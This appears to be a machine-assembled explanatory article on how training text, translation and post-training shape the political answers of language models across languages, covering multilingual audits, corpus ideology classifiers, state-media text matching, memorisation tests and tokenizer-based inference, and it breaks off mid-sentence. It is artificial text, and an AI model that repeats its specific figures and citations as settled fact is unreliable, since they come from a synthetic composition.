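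The World Press Freedom Index, published by Reporters Without Borders, scores countries from 0 to 100. The less free a country's press by this measure, the more often the answer in its own language was the more favourable of the two. In countries with the freest press, the two answers were about equally favourable, or the local-language answer was less favourable.

This pattern could arise because English text is unusually harsh about Turkmenistan or kind about Finland, whatever the Turkmen and Finnish texts are like. The team therefore repeated a sample of the questions using Spanish and Chinese instead of English as the comparison language. The pattern remained in every case except Claude Sonnet with Chinese. It was much weaker for questions about named leaders, probably because the models, especially Claude, are reluctant to judge individual politicians.

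Although there were 4,941 questions, the correlation is based on 37 data points, one for each country. Only six countries fall in the index's worst category (India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkey, Turkmenistan and Vietnam). The team describes the result as correlational and relies on the Llama 2 training experiment for evidence about the cause.

### Could a shortage of text explain the correlation?

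Neither the article's methods nor its supplement includes a control for the amount of text in each language. A referee raised the issue and suggested using censorship data from V-Dem, a research project that rates countries' political institutions. The team replaced the press freedom index with each of five V-Dem measures in turn and found similar patterns with most of them. But all five concern censorship, free expression or control of the media rather than how much text exists, so the correlation does not rule out a quantity effect.

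In its simplest form, though, the scarcity explanation predicts the opposite of what the team found. When there is little local text, *w* is small, so answers in Turkmen and Tajik should be close to the English ones, with some of the smallest gaps in the sample. If scarcity works only in this way, it weakened the correlation with press freedom rather than created it.

Scarcity of text could still contribute indirectly, because state media can make up a larger share of a small body of text, as they do in Uyghur. Scarcity could also make post-training less effective. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri note in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* that earlier research found safety training works less well in languages with fewer resources. If post-training has taught a model to mention criticism of governments, the model may do so less often in Tajik than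 in English. Its Tajik answers would then be more favourable to governments even if the Tajik training text contained no propaganda.

One check by Waight and colleagues counts against this last possibility. They asked the models about the United States and China in all the national languages. A model that was generally less critical in small languages should also have described those two countries more favourably in them, but the answers were mostly no more favourable in the languages of countries with less press freedom. However, the check used only 30 questions per language, and answers in the languages of less free countries did favour China somewhat.

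### Audits that disagree

Audits give conflicting results on questions other than those about a country's own government. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave the political compass test to seven open models in 14 languages. Every model's positions differed significantly between languages. On the social axis, 53 of the 91 language pairs differed for the largest Aya-Expanse model and 16 for the smallest Qwen-3 model. Larger models generally gave answers further to the left and more in favour of personal liberty, but this shift was often weak or absent in Turkish, Persian, Polish and Slovenian.

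Helwe and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models in 33 languages, varying the prompt's language and the nationality the model was told to adopt. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, changing the language spread a model's political positions about two and a half times as widely as changing the nationality.

By contrast, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2026), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found very few differences between languages. They used 239 statements, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, from European voting advice applications, which are websites that match voters with parties. They screened 15 models and kept the six whose answers were reasonably consistent when the wording changed. The models' overall left–right position in the other four languages did not differ significantly from their position in English. Their answers differed on a few single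 issues, such as environmental protection, which they supported more in German, Spanish and Italian. Opinion surveys, however, show considerable differences between the publics of some European countries.

The choice of languages could explain part of the disagreement. Texts in five large Western European languages may express similar views on average, so that *c* − *d* is small even though *w* is large. Chinese and English texts about the Communist Party presumably differ much more.

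But this can't be the whole explanation. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found large differences between English, Spanish and French, all of which Weeber and colleagues also tested. They gave the political compass test to five models, four times in each language. On the economic axis, where lower numbers are further left, GPT-3.5 scored −5.65 in English, −3.53 in Spanish and −0.87 in French. Of the ten possible pairs of models, four or five changed order between English and either Spanish or French. Some of these reversals mean little because the models were almost tied. For example, GPT-4o and Mistral Large were 0.06 points apart on the social axis in English.

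GPT-3.5 was also one of the six models that Weeber and colleagues kept, and in their test its answers differed between languages on only a couple of issues. The same model can therefore look consistent across languages on one questionnaire and very inconsistent on another. Its French training text is the same whichever questionnaire is used, so at least part of the difference must come from the measurement.

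### Translation, wording and measurement invariance

A simple formula shows how a translated questionnaire can lack measurement invariance. It gives the answer to statement *i* as

*x*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ × *θ*,

where *θ* is the respondent's underlying position, *a*ᵢ is how easy the statement is to agree with, and *b*ᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on that position. Invariance requires *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ to be the same in every language. If the French version of a statement is milder than the English one, *a*ᵢ is higher in French, and a respondent with exactly the same position will agree with it more.

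With human respondents, researchers can test for invariance by comparing the patterns of answers in large samples from each group. Repeated runs of one model are not a sample of different people, and the model may not have a stable position *θ*. Levy Yeyati and colleagues therefore changed the questionnaire to see which differences remained, rather than attempting a full test of invariance.

Answers may differ between languages because of translation rather than training data. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, object that audits such as Helwe and colleagues' rely on machine translation, which can reverse the stance of a statement. Official translations may also differ in meaning. But when Levy Yeyati and colleagues replaced the official Spanish and French versions with new machine translations, 12 of the 13 clearest differences between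 languages remained. Quirks in the official translations are therefore unlikely to explain most of what they found.

Rewording had a larger effect. The team translated each version into German and back, which changed the phrasing of most statements but roughly kept their meaning. The table shows how far each model's answers shifted on the economic axis when the language changed from English to Spanish. Positive numbers mean the Spanish answers were further right.

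| Model | Official versions | New Spanish translation | Both languages reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.13 | 2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | 0.25 | −1.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | 0.59 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |

With the official wording, Spanish appears to move GPT-3.5 to the right and barely affect GPT-4o. With the reworded statements, it appears to have no effect on GPT-3.5 and to move the other four models to the left. Some of that apparent leftward move probably comes from the English answers, since rewording the English statements shifted four models 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right. A second political test also produced differences between languages, but not always for the same models or in the same direction.

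Averaging over several prompts reduces only the effects of wording that differs between them. Gurgurov and colleagues used 11 versions of the instruction that introduces each statement but never reworded the statements, so their significance tests can't detect the problem in the table.

The models Gurgurov and colleagues tested also failed to answer much more often in some languages than in others. The larger Aya-Expanse model gave unusable replies about 35 times as often in Persian as in English, which makes its positions in the two languages hard to compare. The researchers suggest that the languages may have had different amounts of training data, though the developers don't publish the figures. If that is right, having little training data may affect whether a model answers a question as well as which opinion it gives.

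Open-ended questions with blinded raters, such as those in the Chinese–English audit, avoid the problem of response scales. They still depend on translation, because the judge has to compare answers written in different languages. To address this, Waight and colleagues showed each pair of answers twice, once in each language. In their 37-country audit, the results for the Claude models were somewhat weaker when the judge read both answers in the national language.

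### Post-training as a third cause

Post-training can also make a model's answers differ between languages, or make them similar. Weeber and colleagues wanted to know why their models gave such similar answers in five languages. A model might have a single set of opinions that it expresses in every language, or it might have separate opinions for each language that happen to agree.

To find out, they further trained two small models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, in English only, using direct preference optimisation. This method takes a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely. The prompts contained 10,000 statements from English-language party manifestos, half left-wing and half right-wing. For the left-wing version of each model, the preferred answer agreed with left-wing statements and disagreed with right-wing ones. The preferences were reversed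 for the right-wing version.

The models' opinions shifted by almost the same amount in all five languages. The main exception was the right-wing Llama model, which differed significantly between languages on the welfare state. The right-wing training had more effect because both models had leaned left beforehand. The method did not change the models' German, French, Spanish or Italian training text, but it did change their answers in those languages. A model's answer in Italian may therefore depend more on English post-training than on text written by Italians.

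If English-only post-training shifts answers equally in every language, the shift cancels when an audit subtracts the English answer from the Italian one. Such a shift could not explain why models are more favourable to China when answering in Chinese, but English-only post-training could explain this if it affected Chinese less than English. Weeber and colleagues tested only languages with plenty of text, so their result does not show how much English training affects answers in a language with less, such as Tajik.

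Post-training can also hide differences between corpora. If a developer trains a model to give the same balanced answer about abortion in every language, a comparison across languages will show no gap, however much the underlying texts differ. Weeber and colleagues accept that the similarity they found before they trained the models themselves could come from either the dominance of English in pretraining or the developers' post-training.

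The developer's choices matter even when the language stays the same. Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o on questions about China, and DeepSeek's answer was more favourable for 99% of the prompts. Lim and Röttger used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure the effects of both language and developer. Switching between English and Chinese changed the distribution of stances by 0.066 on average, and switching between American and Chinese models changed it by 0.056. Chinese developers may use different pretraining text as well as different post-training, so the second figure may reflect both.

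Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that, on the official political compass test, GPT-3.5 scored 4.8 points further right in French than in English, while GPT-5.2 scored 1.7 points further left. French writers are unlikely to have reversed their politics between the two models. OpenAI may have changed how it selected French text, how it did post-training, or both. The size and direction of the gap in one model are therefore weak evidence about French text in general.

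Lerner and Yvon offer evidence that pretraining has a more lasting influence than post-training. They measured the perplexity of models on political texts in 37 languages. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better, and it was generally lower for the texts of social democratic parties than for those of far-right and nationalist parties. Post-training barely changed this pattern. On speeches from the European Parliament, the perplexities of the pretrained and post-trained versions had a correlation of 0.99 across parties.

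But perplexity measures how well a model predicts a party's language, which can stay the same while the opinions the model expresses change. A model that has learned to disagree with nationalist statements may still predict nationalist speeches as well as before. The two results are therefore compatible. Pretraining may determine which political language a model predicts well, while a fairly small amount of post-training determines which opinions it expresses when asked.

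The natural test would be to ask a pretrained model and its post-trained version the same questions in several languages. If the answers already differed between languages before post-training, the corpus would be the likely source. Lerner and Yvon report that Labat and colleagues (2026) found this impractical with surveys, because pretrained models' answers varied too much with the phrasing of the prompt.

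### What an audit needs from corpus data

A careful audit alone can show that people who use the same product in different languages get different answers, and on which subjects. This is worth knowing whatever the cause. As Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out, Spanish speakers who use only Spanish cannot see the answers English speakers get, so they cannot notice the difference or complain about it.

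Tracing the difference to the training text requires information about that text. Suppose that translation and post-training have no effect, and that a model's answers in two languages differ by one point on a ten-point scale. If *w* is 0.8, the average views in the two bodies of text are 1.25 points apart. If *w* is 0.2, they are 5 points apart. An audit would find the same one-point gap whether the writers' views differed mildly, as in the first case, or extremely, as in the second.

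Counts of the relevant text in each language would help narrow down *w*. In the 37-country audit, they could show whether press freedom still predicts the gap between languages with similar amounts of text. The sample is varied enough to try this, since Turkish has a lot of text and a restricted press, while Icelandic has few writers and a much freer press.

Even if press freedom still predicted the gap, the counts would not show who wrote the favourable text. A government may have scripted it, journalists may have censored themselves, or ordinary people may have written what they think. To tell these apart, researchers have to identify the documents in a corpus and their sources.

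## How can the ideological make-up of an open corpus be measured?

Some developers publish their training text, so researchers can examine it for slant directly instead of inferring slant from a model's answers. Researchers have classified samples of documents by political leaning, searched for wording copied from known sources, and counted pages from particular websites. These methods measure different things, and for Chinese, two of them give estimates of the amount of text traceable to state media that differ by a factor of eight.

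### Classifying a sample of documents

Classifying every document in a large corpus would take too long. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues report that one high-end graphics chip took about 24 hours to classify 100,000 documents. At that speed, one chip would take about five years to classify the 189 million Chinese documents in the open corpus CulturaX.

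The team therefore drew random samples of English text, excluding code and mathematics. They took 500,000 documents from Dolma 3, the main pretraining corpus of the open model Olmo 3, and 200,000 from most of the other datasets. They used reservoir sampling, which needs only one pass through the data. To draw *N* documents, a program keeps the first *N*, then accepts each later document with probability *N*/*i*, where *i* is the document's position in the data. Each accepted document replaces a random one in the sample. Every document is equally likely to be in the final sample.

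Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The prompt instructed them to consider the text's vocabulary ("estate tax" or "death tax"), the policies it supports, and what it emphasises or omits. If one model chose left or right and the other chose neutral, the document received the partisan label. If one chose left and the other right, it received Gemma's label. This rule finds more partisan text than either model does alone, but it also mislabels more neutral text as partisan.

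| Dataset | Use | Left (%) | Right (%) | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Post-training of Olmo 3 | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
| Preference pairs | Post-training of Olmo 3 | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

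Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets. The post-training data contained less political text than the pretraining corpora, but it was more lopsided. About 94% of the Dolma 3 sample was neutral, and most neutral text had nothing to do with politics.

The samples are so large that sampling error is small. The 95% confidence interval for Dolma 3's ratio is 1.73 to 1.82, but this interval does not account for labeling errors.

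### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Ceron and colleagues tested the classifier on 2,923 articles from popular American news sites, using articles that human annotators had already rated. Of the articles the classifier labelled left, 83% were left-leaning, and of those it labelled right, 80% were right-leaning. These shares are its precision. It missed 41% of the left-leaning articles and 25% of the right-leaning ones, so its recall, the share it labelled correctly, was 59% for the left and 75% for the right.

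A simple correction uses both measures:

true share = observed share × precision / recall.

Multiplying each share by the classifier's precision removes false positives, and dividing by its recall adds back the documents it missed. For Dolma 3, the left-leaning share becomes 3.84% × 0.83 / 0.59 = 5.4%, and the right-leaning share becomes 2.17% × 0.80 / 0.75 = 2.3%. The left-to-right ratio rises from 1.77 to about 2.3, which agrees with the team's suspicion that they had underestimated the amount of left-leaning text.

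The correction assumes that the classifier performs as well on web pages as on news, which can't be right. Precision depends on how common partisan text is, and 61% of the articles in the news test were partisan, compared with about 6% of Dolma 3 according to the classifier. The news scores imply that the classifier gave a left label to about 8% of the articles that were not left-leaning, and a right label to about 5% of those that were not right-leaning. At those rates, it would have labelled about 8% of Dolma 3 as left-leaning even if the corpus contained no left-leaning text, but it labelled less than 4%. False positives must be rarer on the web, probably because a recipe or a software manual is easy to recognise as neutral.

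A better formula uses the false-alarm rate *f*, the share of other documents that wrongly receive the label:

true share = (observed share − *f*) / (recall − *f*).

The value of *f* for web text is unknown. The table shows how a few possible values would change the Dolma 3 figures if recall stayed the same as in the news test.

| False left labels (%) | False right labels (%) | Corrected left share (%) | Corrected right share (%) | Ratio |
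|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.5 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.1 |

If the classifier wrongly labelled just 2% of the other documents as left, and never made the opposite mistake, those errors would account for almost all of the imbalance. Nothing suggests that its errors are that one-sided. But the same classifier labelled all six datasets, so their shared left lean does not rule out such a bias.

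Ceron and colleagues also ran the classifier on 145 documents from a Dolma corpus, where its recall was much better, at 81% for the left and 89% for the right. They had picked these documents for their closeness to policy debates, and all of them leaned left or right, so the test could not measure how often the classifier mislabels neutral pages. People could check this directly by reading a random sample of the documents it flagged. Reading 400 of those labelled left would give the precision of that label to within about five percentage points. Recall is harder to measure because the missed documents are scattered among the 94% labelled neutral.

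Other research gives reasons to expect different mistakes on different text. In *BiasLab*, a dataset with human annotations of political bias, labelling errors were especially common for subtly right-leaning content, the opposite of the pattern in the news test. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, found that a model fine-tuned on ideology labels had learned to treat an article's sentiment about its topic as a sign of its ideology, which human annotators did not do. The Qwen and Gemma models were prompted without such fine-tuning, so they may not share this fault, but good scores on the usual validation tests would not rule it out.

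### Comparing the data with the model

The left–right labels say little about particular policies, so Ceron and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.4 mini, to judge whether documents supported or opposed each of eight. If *S* documents support a policy and *O* oppose it, the corpus has a stance of

(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*),

which runs from −1 to 1. In RefinedWeb, 2,044 documents supported a "liberal society", meaning civil rights, gender equality and protection for minorities, and 641 opposed it, which gives a stance of 0.52. On law and order, with 705 in favour and 919 against, the stance was −0.13.

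Researchers measured the models' stances with 239 statements from European voting advice applications. Each statement appeared in 72 combinations of wording and instructions, and each model answered every combination 30 times. They then correlated each model's stances with those of its training data across eight policies. The correlation averaged 0.88 across seven model-dataset pairs.

Each of those correlations is based on only eight data points. For Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb, the correlation was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia and The Pile, it was 0.66, with an interval that included zero, partly because Pythia gave so many invalid answers.

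The choice of policies makes a high correlation easy to obtain. Support for four of the eight counts as left-wing (social welfare, environmental protection, a liberal society and an open foreign policy), and support for the rest counts as right-wing. If a corpus and a model both lean left, both will tend to have positive stances on the left-wing policies and negative stances on the right-wing ones. Suppose each one's stances are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8 on the left-wing policies and between −0.8 and −0.2 on the right-wing ones, with no relation between corpus and model within either group. The correlation across all eight would still be about 0.89. A correlation of 0.88 may therefore show little more than that both lean left. A stricter test would reverse the scores on the right-wing policies, so that a higher number always meant further left, and then check whether the model leans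 furthest left on the same policies as its corpus.

The stances in the four pretraining corpora are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so Falcon 2's opinions should match The Pile almost as well as RefinedWeb, the corpus it learned from. A correlation between a model's opinions and a corpus therefore can't show which text the opinions came from. The team also didn't change the data to test for an effect, so the result remains an association.

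*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), by Jaebeom You and colleagues, includes a fine-tuning experiment and reports evidence that bias in web text can carry over into a model's answers. Its main subject is C4, an older web corpus behind Google models such as T5 and PaLM. The team chose 15 political topics and had a language model rate documents from several ideological points of view, to reduce dependence on any single one. They then used equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is small enough to ignore, by a margin fixed in advance. An ordinary significance test checks whether the difference is zero, and in a huge corpus even a trivial difference will be statistically significant.

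C4 leaned clearly left on social and cultural topics such as gender equality, gay and transgender rights, and abortion, but was fairly balanced on economic topics. In RefinedWeb, however, Ceron and colleagues counted almost three documents against free-market policies for every one in favour. The studies used different corpora, topics and methods of rating documents, so each result could be right for its own corpus. The evidence that English web text leans left is therefore stronger for social questions than for economic ones.

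### Matching text to known sources

Researchers can measure an institution's influence on a corpus without judging each document's politics if they already have a collection of text from that institution. For China, Waight and colleagues had 423,134 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,693 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought and carries officially approved content. They compared both collections with all 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX.

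For each document, they listed every sequence of five consecutive words. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the similarity of two documents with *a* and *b* sequences is

shared sequences / √(*a* × *b*).

A pair counted as a match if its similarity was at least 0.2. For example, a scripted article with 400 sequences and a web page with 900 match if they share at least 120, because 120/√(400 × 900) = 0.2. The page can therefore match by reproducing 30% of the article among other material. The threshold is low because web pages also contain menus, advertisements and other articles. Two research assistants checked the threshold by reading pairs with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 85.6% of these pairs involved copying, from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 94.8% did.

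Over 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned particular Chinese leaders or political institutions, the rate was much higher, from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the leader or institution. For football and the weather, it was close to the overall rate. The political rates matter more for a model's answers about Chinese politics than the overall rate does.

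Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known Chinese government or news website. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotechnology company's, a machinery manufacturer's and one for reading fiction. Government and news websites supplied 7.64% of all the Chinese documents, so their pages were only slightly more likely to match than other pages (about 2.6% against 1.6%). State wording had spread so widely that a page's address was a poor guide to whether it contained any. The true share from official and news sources is probably above 12.2%, because the list of news websites was incomplete.

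Matching can miss state influence because it finds only text that resembles the reference collections. It overlooks paraphrases and official articles outside those collections, and it can't detect what censors removed. Waight and colleagues found a higher match rate when they compared a sample of CulturaX with 7.2 million articles from the state news agency Xinhua and almost 90,000 transcripts of state television news.

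Matching can also exaggerate state influence, since a page may repeat official wording without endorsing the official view. A newspaper outside China might quote a speech to criticise it. The research assistants found that many matching pages had no single subject, because they combined several pieces of content. The method also takes a lot of preparation. Researchers had to search about 10 million Chinese newspaper articles to find the scripted ones, and studying another government this way would require a similar collection.

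### Labelling web domains

Web addresses are much easier to collect than scripts. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues started from State Media Monitor, a database that rates state and public media companies on their funding, ownership and editorial control. They used a language model to help find the addresses of the companies' outlets, then checked them by hand. They extracted every page under those 1,183 addresses from FineWeb and FineWeb-2. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles in 114 languages. About half are repeat crawls of the same pages, which the team kept because a model would also be trained on them more than once.

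This method works in any language and doesn't require anyone to judge individual documents. But it classifies publishers rather than text, so a state broadcaster's football report counts as much as its editorial on a border dispute. "State media" is also a broad label, covering both the BBC and Russia's RT. Li and colleagues therefore separate outlets whose editorial line a government controls from editorially independent ones.

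The state media label covers the outlets of every government, so some of the 17.8% of Uyghur pages that come from state media may come from foreign broadcasters that disagree with Beijing. Radio Free Asia, which the United States government funds, has published in Uyghur. The evidence is clearer for Hausa. About 40,000 Hausa pages, or 7.0% of the total, come from state media, but Nigeria's state outlets supply only 323 pages in all languages other than English. Most of the Hausa state media pages must therefore come from foreign governments' broadcasters, and 97.4% of them carry the "independent" label. A model's Hausa text could thus reflect the priorities of editors in Europe more than those of the Nigerian government.

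The make-up of a crawl also changes when publishers block the crawler. Among English-language state media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute a jump in 2016 to more pages from controlled outlets. The share has risen since 2024 because independent broadcasters began to block crawlers, and their pages fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. If an independent broadcaster and a controlled one each publish 1,000 pages a month and the independent one blocks the crawler, the controlled share rises from 50% to 100%, although neither has changed what it publishes.

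State media as a whole made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, down from 0.36% in 2013, so this shift probably has a small effect on a model's general outlook. The labels also add some uncertainty, because the team applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and in 2025 the database reclassified the American government's broadcasters as controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share would have risen from 33% to 82%.

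Domain labels can also measure the balance of left and right. Ceron and colleagues labelled 94 American news sites according to the ratings of their articles, and used these labels to check their classifier. Left-leaning outlets supplied 84.6% of the Dolma 3 documents from those sites and 79.9% of the Dolmino 3 documents. But 74 of the 94 sites, or 79%, were left-leaning. A crawler that took the same number of pages from every site would have produced almost the same result, so the check adds little. It also covered only documents that the classifier had already labelled left or right.

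### Why the figures for Chinese differ

Chinese is the only language with both text matching and domain labels on a large scale. The estimates depend heavily on what counts as state text.

| What counts | Corpus | Share of Chinese documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pages from state media sites of any country | FineWeb-2 | 0.2 |
| Pages that share wording with state-coordinated media | CulturaX | 1.64 |
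| Pages from mainland government or court sites | CulturaX | 1.65 |
| Pages from any known mainland government or news site | CulturaX | 7.64 |

The gap between 0.2% and 1.64% exists mainly because text is copied from one site to another. Most of the matches that Waight and colleagues found were on sites that no list of state media would include. In their test with Wikipedia, only 0.04% of the simplified Chinese documents had a Wikipedia address, but 0.13% of the Chinese documents shared substantial wording with Wikipedia articles.

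The two figures of about 1.65% are similar by coincidence and don't confirm each other. Only 12.2% of the matching pages came from government or news sites, so the two groups can overlap by at most about 0.2% of the corpus. Nearly all the pages on government and court sites failed to match, perhaps because they contain notices and judgments instead of news.

The 0.2% also includes outlets from Singapore, Taiwan and other places. China's state media supply 419,000 pages in all languages other than English, which is less than 0.07% of the 636 million Chinese pages in FineWeb-2. The two corpora both draw on Common Crawl but filter it differently. Both also delete duplicates, so if a scripted article appeared on ten sites, the one remaining copy may be from a company's website rather than a newspaper's.

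Text matching shows better than domain labels how much official wording reaches a model, because domain labels miss copied text. Domain labels allow comparisons across many countries, but the amount of copied text they miss probably varies. In a language with few websites, few other sites may copy state news. The true difference between Uyghur and Chinese could then be smaller than the measured 17.8% against 0.2%.

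### The lack of a common scale

None of these methods can yet show whether Turkish text is more slanted than Vietnamese text. State ownership can be compared across countries to some extent, but it is not an ideology. The left–right classifier measures ideology, but its prompt defines left as Democratic or progressive and right as Republican or conservative. It might therefore label an article defending public health care as left-leaning, even if the article comes from a country where every large party supports public health care and the article would be neutral. A corpus from that country could appear to lean heavily left simply because the midpoint of the scale is American.

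Moving the midpoint would not be enough, because the issues that divide people also differ between countries. In Taiwan, relations with China matter more to party politics than taxes do. A Chinese writer who defends state-owned industry is on the left economically, but many people would call it conservative to defend the established order. Lim and Röttger conclude that measures of political bias should be specific to a language and context. Such measures would describe each country better, but researchers could not directly compare one country's scores with another's.

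Specific questions work better across countries than general labels. Researchers could rate passages on the questions of the World Values Survey, for instance by scoring from 1 to 10 how justifiable divorce is according to a passage. The average rating would estimate *c*, the average view in the local text, on the same scale as the survey's figure for the public. To test for measurement invariance, meaning that raters in different countries use the scale in the same way, researchers could have the same few hundred passages translated into every language. If Turkish raters scored these passages a point higher than others did, researchers could subtract a point from the Turkish raters' other scores.

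People would have to do much of the rating. At the speed Ceron and colleagues report, a classifier could process all 166,000 Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 in under two days. But the classifier would be a language model trained on very little Uyghur, so it might misclassify Uyghur opinions in the same way as the models under study.

Human rating need not be expensive. An annotator for Ceron and colleagues took 22 hours, at 15 euros an hour, to judge 200 English documents on eight policies. At that rate, having two annotators do the same amount of work in each of the 114 languages in WorldStateMedia would cost about 75,000 euros. Finding passages on the right subjects and qualified readers of the smallest languages would add to the cost.

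### Amount and composition side by side

To separate the effect of amount from that of slant, researchers need to measure both for the same corpus and language. The closest existing source is Li and colleagues' table of page counts and state media shares. The sketch below takes a few of its rows and adds two columns that a fuller report would need. A question mark marks a missing figure.

| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | From state media (%) | Of these, under government control (%) | Pages about family life | Average view of divorce in them (1–10) |
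|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 95.1 million | 3.4 | 91.4 | ? | ? |
| Icelandic | 3.0 million | 1.8 | 0.0 | ? | ? |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 586,000 | 7.0 | 95.5 | ? | ? |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0 | 2.7 | ? | ? |
| Amharic | 428,000 | 6.5 | 43.7 | ? | ? |
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8 | 58.5 | ? | ? |

Serbian in Latin script and Hausa have almost the same number of pages and the same share from state media, but nearly all of the Serbian state media pages come from government-controlled outlets, compared with hardly any of the Hausa ones. A regression on the amount of text would not capture this difference.

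The Serbian row also shows that the first column can be misleading. FineWeb-2 has another 4.2 million pages of Serbian in Cyrillic script and 21.2 million pages labeled Bosnian. If much of the "Bosnian" is really Serbian, as in HPLT 3.0, there is far more Serbian text than the table shows. Each row would therefore also need an estimate of how many pages are really in that language.

The last two columns correspond to *n* and *c* in the earlier formula, so they matter most for predicting a model's answer about divorce. Researchers would have to fill them in separately for each subject. For most commercial models, outsiders cannot fill in even the first column.

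## What can be learned about a corpus that is kept secret?

The developers of the most widely used models do not publish their training text, so outsiders have to infer what it contains from indirect evidence. They can test which phrases a model has memorized, study the software that splits its text into tokens, and read any disclosures the law requires. To tell scarcity from slant, they would need to know *n*, the amount of text on a subject in a language, and *c*, the average view in that text. The available evidence shows roughly how much text there is in a language, but reveals very little about *c*.

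### Phrases that models know by heart

Language models memorise a small part of their training text word for word. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1% for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Testing whether a model has seen one particular article is therefore very hard. But the rate rises with the size of the model and the number of times a passage is repeated, so a slogan that newspapers have printed thousands of times should be detectable in a model. Chinese state media repeat many such slogans.

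The team used lasso regression, a statistical method that selects a small set of useful predictors, to find the 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web pages. In January 2025 they gave the first ten words of each phrase to three OpenAI models and two Anthropic models. They counted a phrase as memorised if changing fewer than 40% of the characters would turn the model's ending into the real one. By this measure, the models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases.

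That figure needs a benchmark, because any model that has read a lot of Chinese can finish some stock phrases. The team ran the same test on about 1,000 phrases typical of web pages that shared little wording with state media. The published examples are mostly boilerplate, such as a notice on the news portal Sina that publishing an article does not imply endorsing it. The models completed the state phrases at least as often as the web phrases. The state phrases were also harder to predict by a standard measure (entropy), so the models were probably not just guessing.

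The comparison has weaknesses, however. A developer who strips legal notices from web pages would lower the rate for the comparison phrases without adding any state media. Many of the phrases also overlap. Two of the published state examples are the same slogan about Xi Jinping Thought, shifted by one word, so the 1,000 phrases provide less evidence than 1,000 independent phrases would.

Slogans also spread beyond the newspapers that print them, so a model could have learned one from a company's website. To check for whole articles, the team took 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, and picked three consecutive sentences at random from each. When given the first half of a passage, the models reproduced the rest in 50 cases, covering 37 passages. Claude 3 Opus accounted for 26 of the 50 cases and GPT-4o for nine. This is good evidence that the training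 data included longer stretches of scripted news, although the text may have come from sites that had copied it from the newspapers.

### Why a memorisation rate is not a share of the corpus

Claude 3 Opus completed about 0.4% of the random passages, and the models completed 3% to 10% of the selected phrases. Both tests used state-coordinated text, so the difference comes from the passages' length and how the team chose them. Neither figure estimates how much of the corpus is state media.

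Suppose two corpora each contain 10 million Chinese pages, 1% of them state articles. The state articles all repeat the same slogans in the first corpus, but each is worded differently in the second. A memorisation test would find much more memorised state text in a model trained on the first. If the first corpus then gained another 10 million pages from other sources, the share of state articles would halve, but the slogans would occur as often as before, so a model trained on it would probably still reproduce them word for word.

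Whether a model memorises a text depends heavily on how often the text is repeated, so memorisation is a poor guide to what share of the writing on a question is slanted. That share should matter more for the model's opinions.

When Solomon Messing, a co-author of the study, reran the test on 2026 models, they completed far more of the phrases than the older models had, and they still completed state phrases at least as often as general web phrases. Newer and larger models memorise more of everything, so the increase does not show that developers are using more state media.

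### Working backwards from a tokenizer

Developers build a tokenizer from a sample of text, usually by byte-pair encoding. A program starts with single bytes, which in English correspond to letters. It counts how often each pair of neighbours occurs in the sample, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats this until it has as many tokens as the developers want. The ordered list of merges is often public even when the model is not, because customers use the tokenizer to estimate what a query will cost.

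Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, worked out the proportions of languages in the sample from the order of the merges. A small example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose the sample contains only English and Spanish, and that four pairs of letters occur this often:

| Pair | Per 1,000 letters of English | Per 1,000 letters of Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| th | 30 | 0 |
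| de | 10 | 30 |
| qu | 1 | 13 |
| ng | 8 | 0 |

Let *e* be the English share of the sample. If the tokenizer merged "th" before "de", then "th" must have been at least as frequent in the mixture:

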